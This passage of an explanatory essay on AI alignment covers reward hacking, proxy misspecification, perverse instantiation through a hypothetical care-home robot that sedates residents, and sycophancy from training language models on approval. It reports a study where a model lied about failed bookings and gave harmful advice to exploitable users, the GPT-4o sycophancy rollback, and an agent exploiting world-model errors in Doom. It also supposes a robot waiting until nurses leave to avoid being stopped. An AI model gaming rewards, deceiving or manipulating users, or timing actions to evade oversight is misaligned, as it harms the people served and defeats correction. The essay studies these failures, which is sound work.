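Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards every room equally is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 points, above a clean kitchen alone.

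The main theorem implies that no useful simplification of the true reward is completely safe if an agent may use any policy, including ones that act partly at random. In that case, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

To see why, suppose the true reward and the proxy both rank tea above jokes and jokes above idling. By the true reward, an hour of jokes is worth the same as a 50% chance of tea and a 50% chance of idling. By the proxy, it is worth the same as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of idling. If the robot is offered a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of idling, the lottery scores higher than jokes by the true reward but lower by the proxy, so the pair is hackable. The two rewards can avoid every such conflict only if they agree on the exact odds, and then they rank every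 option the same way. This argument covers policies that can choose a plan at random at the start and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues use a more technical proof for policies that depend only on the current state.

If the agent has only a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random, then except in a degenerate case there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without ranking them all equally. Such a proxy isn't always a simplification of the true reward, because it may have to distinguish between policies that the true reward ranks equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies the degenerate case and extends the theory to errors in the world model.

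Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, it counts a proxy for dishwashing as hackable because solving climate change would score badly on it, even though a robot learning to wash dishes won't discover how to solve climate change. The theorem shows that the form of the proxy alone can't make an agent safe, so designers have to restrict what the agent can do or how hard it optimizes. Only experiments can show how much of either restriction a given system needs.

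### Over-optimization in experiments

In the best-known case, from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the score of a boat-racing video game. The agent went in circles collecting bonus items and never finished the course.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into two overlapping kinds. In some, like the boat race, the agent follows the rules but the score rewards the wrong thing. In others, the score is reasonable but the agent exploits a fault in its environment. For example, a program evolved to win a version of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board requested moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. Designers can fix a bad score by changing what it rewards, but they need to repair a faulty environment or add constraints.

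In 2022 Pan and colleagues tested the problem more systematically by training agents to maximize flawed proxy rewards, which they wrote by hand for several simulated environments. According to Skalse and colleagues, this led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A developer who tested the agent shortly before the collapse would have concluded that the proxy worked.

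Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the same pattern in language models in 2022. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. To keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they penalize it for moving away from its original behavior, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues report the study's main result as a fall in the language model's true performance once the KL divergence grew too large.

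Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the language model behaves as before, except that 1% of the time it produces an answer that mistakenly receives a reward of 1,000. Its average reward rises by about 10. The average would rise by the same amount if the model instead produced an answer with a mistaken reward of one million 0.001% of the time. This second policy is far closer to the original, so it can incur a much smaller penalty. With heavy-tailed errors, this can continue indefinitely, making the average reward arbitrarily high while the penalty approaches zero and the answers get no better.

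Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a language model, the rewards were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for inputs with extreme rewards. Using the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, and the penalty would have far outweighed that gain. They found no sign of the catastrophic case, though both reward models are small by today's standards and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

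But if the tails are light, the fall in performance that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. According to Kwa and colleagues, the likely one is that error and true value aren't independent. Features that wrongly raise a reward model's score may also make an answer worse. Even unbiased errors can cause problems if their size depends on an answer's true value. Suppose a score is noisy for mediocre answers and exact for all others. The very highest scores will then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and more searching will stop finding better answers.

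Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out enormous errors, but it can misspecify the reward in a new way. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program. Real financial gains and losses are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would penalize a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

### Confusing reward with value

Designers often misspecify a reward by giving an agent credit for reaching a state that leads to the goal. This mistake is especially easy to make because reaching such a state is helpful. The state has high value, meaning that a good agent can expect a lot of reward after it, but it may not be worth anything in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that even slightly confusing reward with value can produce the worst possible behavior.

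Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, explains the result with an agent that moves between three states. The agent waits a long time in a neutral state, passes through an intermediate state where it loses 1 point per step, reaches a goal that gives a large reward, and then returns to the neutral state. If the wait lasts about 100 steps and the goal gives 1,000 points, an agent that keeps repeating this cycle earns 999 points every 102 steps, or about 9.8 per step.

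Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state 50 points because it leads to the goal. By this proxy, going round earns about 10 points per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 50. The agent therefore stays there forever, losing 1 true point per step, which is the worst result possible. The theorem covers any proxy of the form

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

up to a change of scale. However small β is, as long as it doesn't shrink to zero, a large enough goal and a long enough wait make the agent stop halfway.

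This happened in a 2017 experiment that Van Roy describes. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and trained a reward function on their choices. In the game, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and people preferred clips in which the player was getting closer to the key. The trained reward function rewarded being at the top of the ladder for its own sake, so the agent climbed up and stayed there. Van Roy suggests learning reward and value separately, by assuming that a person who judges a clip also considers what is likely to happen after it ends.

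The result is also relevant to LeCun's design. His planner adds up the critic's value estimates for every predicted state, so a plan that waits in a promising state has that state's high estimate counted again at each step. Over a long horizon, waiting could score better than moving on. Planners that use the critic only at the last predicted state don't have this problem.

### Should an agent search for highly rated plans at all?

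In 2022, AI safety researcher Alex Turner went further, arguing that people shouldn't build agents that search for whatever plan an evaluator rates most highly. Such an agent works against itself, because its search turns up plans that fool the evaluator, and it must then spend effort making the evaluator harder to fool. Turner thought it wiser for an agent to choose which plans to think about and for how long, and to leave large parts of the range of possible plans unexplored. Someone planning a friend's birthday party does something like this. She thinks of a few things the friend enjoys and picks one, without searching for the party she would rate highest.

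A commenter who shared this view compared choosing a plan to finding pictures of faces with an imperfect face detector. A program that can change every pixel freely will find meaningless patterns that the detector rates as extremely face-like. But suppose a network trained to generate realistic faces makes 10,000 pictures, and the program keeps the five with the highest ratings. The commenter expected all five to be faces, because the generator hardly ever produces the patterns that fool the detector.

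An opponent replied that this is safe only while the search is weak. If one generated picture in a million fools the detector, choosing the best of 10,000 is fairly safe, but choosing the best of ten million is not. He also saw no reason why the plans an agent leaves out should be the ones that fool its evaluator. If designers could recognize those plans, they would already have solved much of the problem. Others worried that an agent that searches harder might outcompete one that holds back. Turner thought the opposite, because trying to consider every plan wastes computation.

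The two sides also disagreed about agents that act from habit, using a policy trained by a critic. One side argued that even if the critic would rate counterfeiting money as highly as earning it, an agent that only ever earned money during training may have no tendency to counterfeit, because the critic never had a chance to reinforce it. The other side argued that a critic that overrates blue objects will push the policy towards them whenever the agent encounters any, and a clever agent might later start painting things blue. The danger is more direct for planners, because a planner can imagine counterfeiting, use the critic to score it and act on that score without ever having tried it.

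Turner's argument is therefore a reason to avoid planners of LeCun's kind. In practice, though, many planners already sample only a few thousand plans, often close to what a trained policy suggests, which gives them some of the same protection as the face generator. Engineers can also limit the search deliberately, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better plans instead of taking the best.

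Another objection is that real algorithms never perfectly optimize their score. They stop early, miss better plans and learn imperfect critics. Byrnes accepts this but denies that it makes the resulting agents kind. A ruthless agent can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences, or want something other than its exact reward. In his view, the danger is that the agent doesn't care whether people live or die. An agent that wants a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies is no safer than one that wants only paperclips. If today's methods produce agents without long-term goals, he expects developers to keep working until they get agents that have them, because difficult projects require such goals.

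Weak optimization can limit the harm that bad goals do, although Byrnes is right that it doesn't give an agent good goals. In the example of smiles and rest, the residents are better off with a robot that stops after five smiles than with no robot, even though its only goal is smiles. But the score keeps rising after further smiles start to make the residents worse off, so nobody can tell from the score when the robot should stop.

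## What goes wrong when the score is a measure of human happiness?

So far the care-home robot has had three options: tea, jokes and idling. Suppose it can also open the medicine cabinet, and its world model correctly predicts that a certain sedative leaves people drowsy, with their faces fixed in a smile. An hour under the sedative produces 40 smiles and uses 2 units of energy, so its cost is 2 × 2 − 40 = −36. Jokes have a cost of −9 and tea −8, so the robot chooses the sedative.

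The robot is working as designed, and changing the weight on energy doesn't help. The sedative uses no more energy than tea and brings more smiles, so it beats tea at any weight. Above a weight of 18, the robot idles, since idling brings 4 smiles and uses no energy. The designers could ban sedatives, but then the best plan might be tickling, which many people hate even though it makes them smile. Tickling brings 25 smiles for 3 units of energy (cost −19).

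### Hibbard's proposal and its critics

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed making human happiness the basic goal of intelligent machines. He wanted an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because he thought any set of laws would be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

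Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recognizer permanently into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and work towards it. This design came 21 years before LeCun's paper and is very close to its fixed intrinsic cost and learned critic.

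The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that an imaginary drug he called "euphoride", or vast numbers of tiny smiling mannequins, would satisfy such a machine. In an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent machine would have a simulation model of the world rather than just react to the nearest smile. The model would connect happiness with family, freedom, friends and useful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. As an example, he said that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but never thinks of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder.

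A good world model rules out some bad plans. If the sedative shortened the residents' lives, a robot with a long planning horizon would count the lost smiles and look for a gentler drug. But knowing that friendship makes people happy only gives the robot one more way to produce smiles, and it will use whichever way takes the least effort. Hibbard, by contrast, has come to value his wife for herself, far beyond the simple rewards that first attached him to her. A robot's critic might likewise learn to value people for themselves, or it might learn to value something arbitrary, such as tea cups.

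The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he asked whether a machine trained to recognize smiling faces would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces once it became powerful enough. Hibbard (2006) called this a poor implementation of his idea in an email titled *Re: Two draft papers*. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognize human expressions more accurately than people do and wouldn't classify a tiny picture as a human face.

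Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) replied that labeled examples alone do not determine which concept a machine learns. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every possible image into yes or no, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labeled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so even a billion labels leave an enormous number. Which of these the machine learns depends on the learning method's built-in biases, and that concept may match people's judgments on every training photograph but differ from them on things nobody photographed.

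Hibbard has turned out to be largely right about recognition. Today's image models easily tell a drawn smiley from a living face, because the concepts they favor for ordinary pictures are fairly close to ours. Yudkowsky's second argument is stronger, since it applies even if the recognizer is perfect. A machine that agreed with Hibbard about every possible smile would still pursue smiles rather than happiness. While it was weak, it could produce them only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was strong enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Similarly, the care-home robot would pass every test its designers ran before it got the key to the medicine cabinet.

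By then Hibbard had revised his plan. In 2004 he proposed that the recognizer keep learning, rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognized. Yudkowsky thought this would only lead the machine to mass-produce things that count as people and say yes. By 2008 Hibbard had also replaced expressions of happiness with "long-term life satisfaction", which is a much better measure. But in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) he acknowledged a real flaw in the plan, which was that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face story, and considered it moot.

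In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its best-known name, perverse instantiation, which means achieving a goal in a way that fits its wording but defeats its purpose. John Danaher's summary for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, gives a series of examples. An AI told to make people smile paralyzes their facial muscles in a grin. If it is told to do this without interfering with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centers. The worry is much older than Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on this problem, compares it with the story of King Midas and mentions a 1947 story about AI, *With Folded Hands*.

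Programming languages have no term for "happiness", as Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence*, so a programmer has to define it. The programmer can't use other human words such as "enjoyment", because the definition must ultimately be written in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory. Designers can instead train a network on examples, but then the definition is whatever the network learned.

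### From a smile to a good life

Smiles are a poor measure of feelings. People smile when they are embarrassed or polite, and Parkinson's disease can leave a contented person with an almost motionless face. A robot that counts smiles would learn to ignore a resident with the disease, because good company doesn't change her expression. Suppose the designers replace the robot's camera with a perfect instrument for measuring how pleasant each moment feels. A sedative that fixes people's faces in a smile would no longer work unless it also felt wonderful, but the robot's best plan would be to give people a drug that does feel wonderful.

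Pleasant moments also don't add up to a satisfying life. A resident might spend a miserable week writing a letter to the daughter she hasn't spoken to for ten years, and be glad for the rest of her life that she did. A robot that scores each hour by how happy she feels would keep interrupting her with jokes. The designers could instead ask residents once a month how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. Her answer would reflect the lasting value of the letter, but it would also depend partly on her mood at the time, and the robot could raise it by serving cake just before she was asked.

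Reports also shift as people adapt. Someone who loses the use of her legs may rate her life at 3 and, two years later, at 7. She may have found new pleasures, stopped comparing her life with the old one, or come to mean something different by a 7, and the number doesn't show which. In the 1980s the economist Amartya Sen argued against measuring welfare by satisfaction because people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to be content with very little. A planner may be able to raise the score with less effort by teaching the residents to expect nothing than by giving them what they hope for. This is a mild version of the flaw that Hibbard acknowledged in 2012.

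Even a perfect measure of happiness might leave out something people value. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. People inside it would believe they were writing a great novel or making friends while floating in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, reply that people may refuse because they distrust the machine or are attached to their current lives.

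What counts as a failure depends on which side is right. If Nozick is right, a robot that perfectly maximized pleasure would still be pursuing the wrong thing. If the hedonists are right, the electrodes might be a success, and people's dislike of them is a bias. Most designers would prefer not to risk the residents' lives on either answer, but giving a planner a pleasure score risks them on the hedonists being right.

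### Adding up many people's happiness

A robot that looks after several people also needs a rule for combining their happiness. Suppose a home has four residents, whose happiness is 8, 7, 6 and 3 on a scale where 0 means life is neither good nor bad.

| Change | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 6 |
| The unhappiest resident leaves | 21 | 7 |
| The home admits 30 people with happiness 1 | 54 | 1.6 |

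A robot that maximizes the residents' average happiness scores higher once the unhappiest resident is gone, whether she has moved to another home or died. Hibbard warned in 2001 that maximizing average happiness might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He recommended a mother's love as the model, since a mother values each child and gives her attention where it is most needed. But the obvious formula for that, maximizing the happiness of the worst-off person, has the same fault. If the unhappiest resident scores 3 and the next unhappiest scores 6, the lowest score rises from 3 to 6 when the unhappiest leaves.

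A robot that maximizes total happiness has a reason to fill the care home with people whose lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general version of this result the Repugnant Conclusion. An AI that could build things wouldn't need to use people. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* describes Bostrom's example of vats holding trillions of human dopamine circuits, bathed in chemicals that produce bliss. If each circuit counted for even a little pleasure, the vats would score higher than any care home.

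The designers can block both tricks by fixing the list of people. If the robot always divides by the original four and counts anyone who is gone as a 0, losing the unhappiest resident lowers the average from 6 to 5.25, and new arrivals don't affect it. This works as long as nobody's happiness is negative. If a resident at −2 dies, their score rises to 0 and the average goes up. A fixed list also doesn't stop the robot from using the sedative, which works just as well on the original four.

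### LeCun's social drives

LeCun's proposed intrinsic cost includes drives to seek people's company and praise, to enjoy their joy and to dislike their pain, but his paper describes each in only a few words. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes tried to work out what engineers would actually build. He offered his version as a guess and invited LeCun to correct it.

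In this version, a robot records video while it moves around at random. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether anyone nearby feels joy, whether anyone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. A formula combines the answers:

score = w₁ × interaction + w₂ × company + w₃ × joy + w₄ × praise − w₅ × pain

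A neural network learns to predict this score from video. The engineers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost, where a higher predicted score means a lower cost.

Byrnes imagines that the robot straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, and that in their delirium they keep thanking it. He gives this scene 10 for each of the four good things and 0 for pain. With every weight set to 1, the score is 40, the highest possible. A pleasant tea where the residents mostly talk to one another might get 5 for interaction, 9 for company, 7 for joy, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, for a score of 22.

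He doesn't think the robot would necessarily go looking for heroin, since people know that heroin would feel good and most don't want it. But he thinks some failure of this kind is likely, because the design depends on two learned components that may both go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The network has to rate scenes unlike any in its training videos, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the robot has tried. The planner's search makes both problems worse, because it favors overrated plans.

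If the network gives high scores to meaningless patterns, engineers can reduce the problem by adding those patterns to the training set with low ratings. The heroin case is harder, because the people in the beds may well be feeling joy, and an honest rater who followed the instructions might give the scene full marks. The fault would then lie in the five questions. Adding a sixth, such as "Did these people agree to this?", would rule out the straps, but the designers would then need to consider what a robot could persuade people to agree to.

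### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Silver and Sutton (2025) proposed a more flexible plan in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They predicted that AI agents would soon gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. These agents, they argued, could get their rewards from the world's many measurable signals, such as health metrics, exam results, profits and energy consumption.

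The agent would combine these signals to suit each user. Someone who asks to get fitter might get a reward based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. Someone who wants to learn Spanish might get one based on exam results. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use those reports to correct the reward. Silver and Sutton call this optimization on two levels. With 100 signals, a simple version would be

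reward = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₁₀₀x₁₀₀,

where the x's are the signals and the θ's are their weights. On the lower level the agent acts to increase the reward, and on the upper level the system adjusts the weights to increase the user's satisfaction.

This would fix the care-home robot's first mistake. After a week of jokes, the residents would report that they were tired of them and missed talking. The system would put less weight on smiles and more on minutes of conversation, and the robot would go back to making tea. In a podcast, Silver made the same point about a famous thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible covers the world in them. He argued that if the AI also responded to people's distress and happiness, it would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset them. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe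 would take an enormous amount of research.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes rejects the plan. An agent with the fitness reward could threaten to kill its user unless they exercise, drug them so that they sleep longer, or strap their step counter to a paint shaker. An agent with the Spanish reward could bribe or threaten the examiner. If people's feedback is part of the reward, the agent can force them to give good feedback. Byrnes considers the whole range of possible weights dangerous, and he argues that adjusting them doesn't help if every setting gives a powerful agent a reason to do something terrible.

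That is a strong claim to base on a handful of examples, and it is wrong for weak agents. A fitness app that can only send messages can't force anyone to run. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also gives Silver some support, since revising the score works there as long as people can react in time. The sedative breaks this condition because sedated residents don't complain. The upper level receives either no feedback or a few thumbs up, so it leaves the weights alone. Silver's plan works when people can see the harm and can still object in time, but the agents he and Sutton hope for would be good at finding strategies that people don't understand.

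### Would a clever machine know that nobody meant this?

Many people first find these stories silly, because a machine clever enough to drug a whole care home would surely realize that nobody wanted it to. Loosemore (2014) argued this point in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He wrote that if a person suggested making humanity happy by rewiring everyone to enjoy sitting in a jar, most of us would question that person's sanity, and he saw no reason to call a machine superintelligent for suggesting the same thing.

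Loosemore mainly objects to an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, that the machine would act as if its reasoning could not be wrong. An intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its reasoning can go wrong and that its designers may have made mistakes. Yet the stories only work if it answers "I don't care" when its programmers object that the dopamine drip is one of those mistakes. Loosemore thinks a machine that knows it is fallible but acts as if it weren't contains a contradiction. He expects such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

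Bostrom answers that the AI may understand perfectly well what its programmers meant, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of the paper, added that the doomsday stories don't require the AI to be certain of anything. The AI listens to the protests and believes them, but they don't change its goal.

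The care-home robot shows how this works in an explicit planner. Given the plan to use the sedative, an excellent world model predicts 40 smiles and 2 units of energy. It also predicts that the nurses will be horrified and that the designers will say they never meant this. The cost function takes only smiles and energy as inputs, so it returns −36. What the world model contains about the designers' intentions affects the decision only if it changes the predicted smiles or energy. For instance, if the nurses would stop the robot after ten minutes, the plan loses most of its smiles, so the robot has a reason to wait until they have gone home.

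The robot can still choose the sedative when it is unsure the drug will work. Suppose it gives the sedative a 50% chance of working and predicts that the residents won't smile at all if it fails. The expected cost is 4 − 20 = −16, which is still better than the cost of telling jokes. The chance would have to fall below about one in three before the robot chose jokes. Loosemore wants the robot to doubt whether smiles were the right goal, not just whether the drug works, but a planner with a fixed cost function can't represent that doubt unless its designers add a way to do so. Such a planner also wouldn't redesign itself to pursue more than smiles, because the new version would do worse by its present score.

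Loosemore does have a good reply to one version of the story. He suggests a separate piece of code that checks each plan with the programmers. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why it would rewire them before checking, when the rule is to check first. The answer depends on how the engineers write the rule. If approval is just another term in the cost function, rewiring is one way to get it. If the code blocks every plan, including the rewiring, until someone has approved it, the machine can't rewire people first, but it could still describe the plan in a way that gets it approved.

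His argument holds up much better when applied to language models. He blamed the doomsday stories on a picture of AI as a logic engine with an explicit goal. He contrasted this with systems in which many small units settle on an answer together, so that context shapes the motives as well as the thinking. He observed that nobody had built a working general intelligence of the logical kind, while about seven billion people were working examples of the other kind. A language model is much closer to the second kind. If the care home's designers replaced the formula with a language model that scored each predicted outcome by whether the residents had enjoyed good company, it would give the sedative a very low score, because the same network that understands what the designers meant would be doing the scoring.

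Even Byrnes partly agrees, arguing that today's language models inherit their behavior from human text, so their apparent kindness is real evidence that they aren't secretly indifferent to people. He expects this to become less true as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. So the useful question for language models is what happens when training starts to reward a well-meaning model for pleasing its users.

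### Training language models on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In three of the four settings, the same model simulated the users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and in the fourth GPT-4o-mini did. The researchers trained the Llama model on that feedback, then repeated the process with the new version.

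Within a few rounds, the model learned to do harm. It encouraged users to take drugs or steal when they wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it told users their trip was booked, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while treating nearly everyone else properly.

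The obvious remedies worked badly. Adding ordinary safety training data had little effect on the harmful behavior, even at 75% of the mix, though it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

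Williams and colleagues also gave the model a private space in which to reason before it answered. There, the model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This is a problem for Loosemore's argument, because the model had the right concept and used it to defend the wrong action. The researchers acknowledge that what a model writes before answering may not reflect how it reaches its decision. They also designed their simulated users to be easy to exploit, and the model is very small by today's standards. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so with real people.

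A real case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and started withdrawing it the following Monday.

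The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to decide whether the training had worked, so a model that was good at winning approval was likely to pass. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat it as a reason to block a release. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up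 data risky.

Another developer reached nearly the same conclusion. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how a team improved chatbot characters already in public use. Predictions of users' thumbs up mostly matched the team's main measure of quality but were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you and good night, so the predictor learned to favor flattery. They also skip it when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it when they get an answer, so the predictor favored long answers over useful questions. The team now uses these predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

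*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. The condition is that agreeable but wrong answers make up a larger share of the model's highly rewarded answers than of its answers overall. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, but 40% of its top-rated tenth do. Training the model to imitate that tenth would roughly double the flattery. This can happen even if nobody rewards flattery on purpose and most of the top-rated answers are honest. In tests on several models and datasets, the difference between the two shares predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

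The condition assumes that the model already flatters people some of the time. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026) finds that sycophancy arises mainly in the earlier stages of training, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers that its developers have selected. The two results are compatible, since a reward can only amplify flattery that the model already produces, but they call for different fixes. A developer who stopped using thumbs-up data would remove one cause of OpenAI's failure, but would probably still have a model that flatters people, because it would have learned from the same examples.

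## What happens when the simulation itself is wrong?

Suppose the designers of the care home's robot get the cost function right. It measures good company exactly and rates an injury as far worse than a dull afternoon. The robot can still do harm, because it applies this cost function to predictions, which may be wrong. Its world model learned from a year of afternoons in the lounge, when residents danced only if a physiotherapist was there to steady them. The data included no falls, so the world model predicts a cheerful hour of dancing, which the cost function scores at −14, compared with the usual −8 for tea. The robot puts on a waltz on a day when the physiotherapist is away, and a resident breaks a hip.

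Every world model makes mistakes, and many do little damage. If the model underrates a good plan, the robot only misses an opportunity. Overrated plans are a bigger problem because the search tends to pick them. This problem is called model exploitation, and it can happen even when the cost function is perfect. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that the search can lower the predicted cost while drifting out of distribution, towards plans unlike any in the training data, where training has not corrected the world model's errors.

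### A game learned inside a simulation

In the best-known demonstration, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scene from the video game Doom without letting it practice in the game itself. The player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters at the far end of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 counts as solving the task.

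The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each screen image into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die, based on the player's action and what had happened so far. The researchers then connected a controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers to the world model instead of the game. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the controller that survived longest in the simulation.

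In early runs, the controller learned to exploit errors in the world model. In some games, it moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all, and it could also put out a fireball that was starting to form by moving a certain way. No movement does this in the real game. The world model had learned the rules only roughly and didn't keep track of how many monsters there were. The controller also had access to the world model's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to letting a player see inside the game engine.

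Adding randomness made cheating harder. The world model gives probabilities for several possible next states, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the simulation picks unlikely ones. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same experiment, reports these average scores:

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
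| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Moving at random scores 210 in the real game, and the best earlier program scored 820. At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was almost perfect in the simulation but slightly worse than random in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so the controller had nothing to learn. At 1.15, the simulation was harder than the real game, and the controller beat the earlier record. At 1.30, the simulation was harder still, and the real score fell to 753, just enough to count as solving the task.

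The simulated score was highest where the real score was lowest, so using it to choose the temperature would have led to the worst setting. The researchers found the best setting by trying the controllers in the real game. That does little harm when failure means losing a round of Doom, but a care home can't test a robot's dancing plans that way.

The problem persists in the much larger video models now used to train robots. *WoVR* (2026) notes that these models can generate a convincing video of a robot succeeding in a physically impossible way, and that training then rewards the robot for it. According to *PlayWorld* (2026), training can gradually push a robot towards exploiting such errors, so that it seems to improve in simulation while its real success rate falls. However, many of the policies trained in that project worked well on the real robot.

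### Why exploitation is hard to rule out

A sufficiently accurate world model might seem to solve the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, proves that accuracy alone isn't enough. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average in reality, with later rewards discounted, and let Ĵ(π) be the total that the world model predicts. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

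J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′).

In other words, π is really better, but the world model ranks π′ higher. The definition copies the one for hackable rewards, but with a wrong world model instead of a wrong reward. It depends only on how the model ranks policies. A world model that predicted exactly half the true total for every policy would be unexploitable, because it would still rank them correctly. Even a very accurate model would be exploitable if it ranked two nearly equal policies in the wrong order.

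The main theorem is that, on a large enough set of policies, every imperfect world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in the same order as in reality, or unless all the policies earn the same total, either in reality or in the model. A set is large enough if it contains some policy and every policy made by slightly changing its probabilities.

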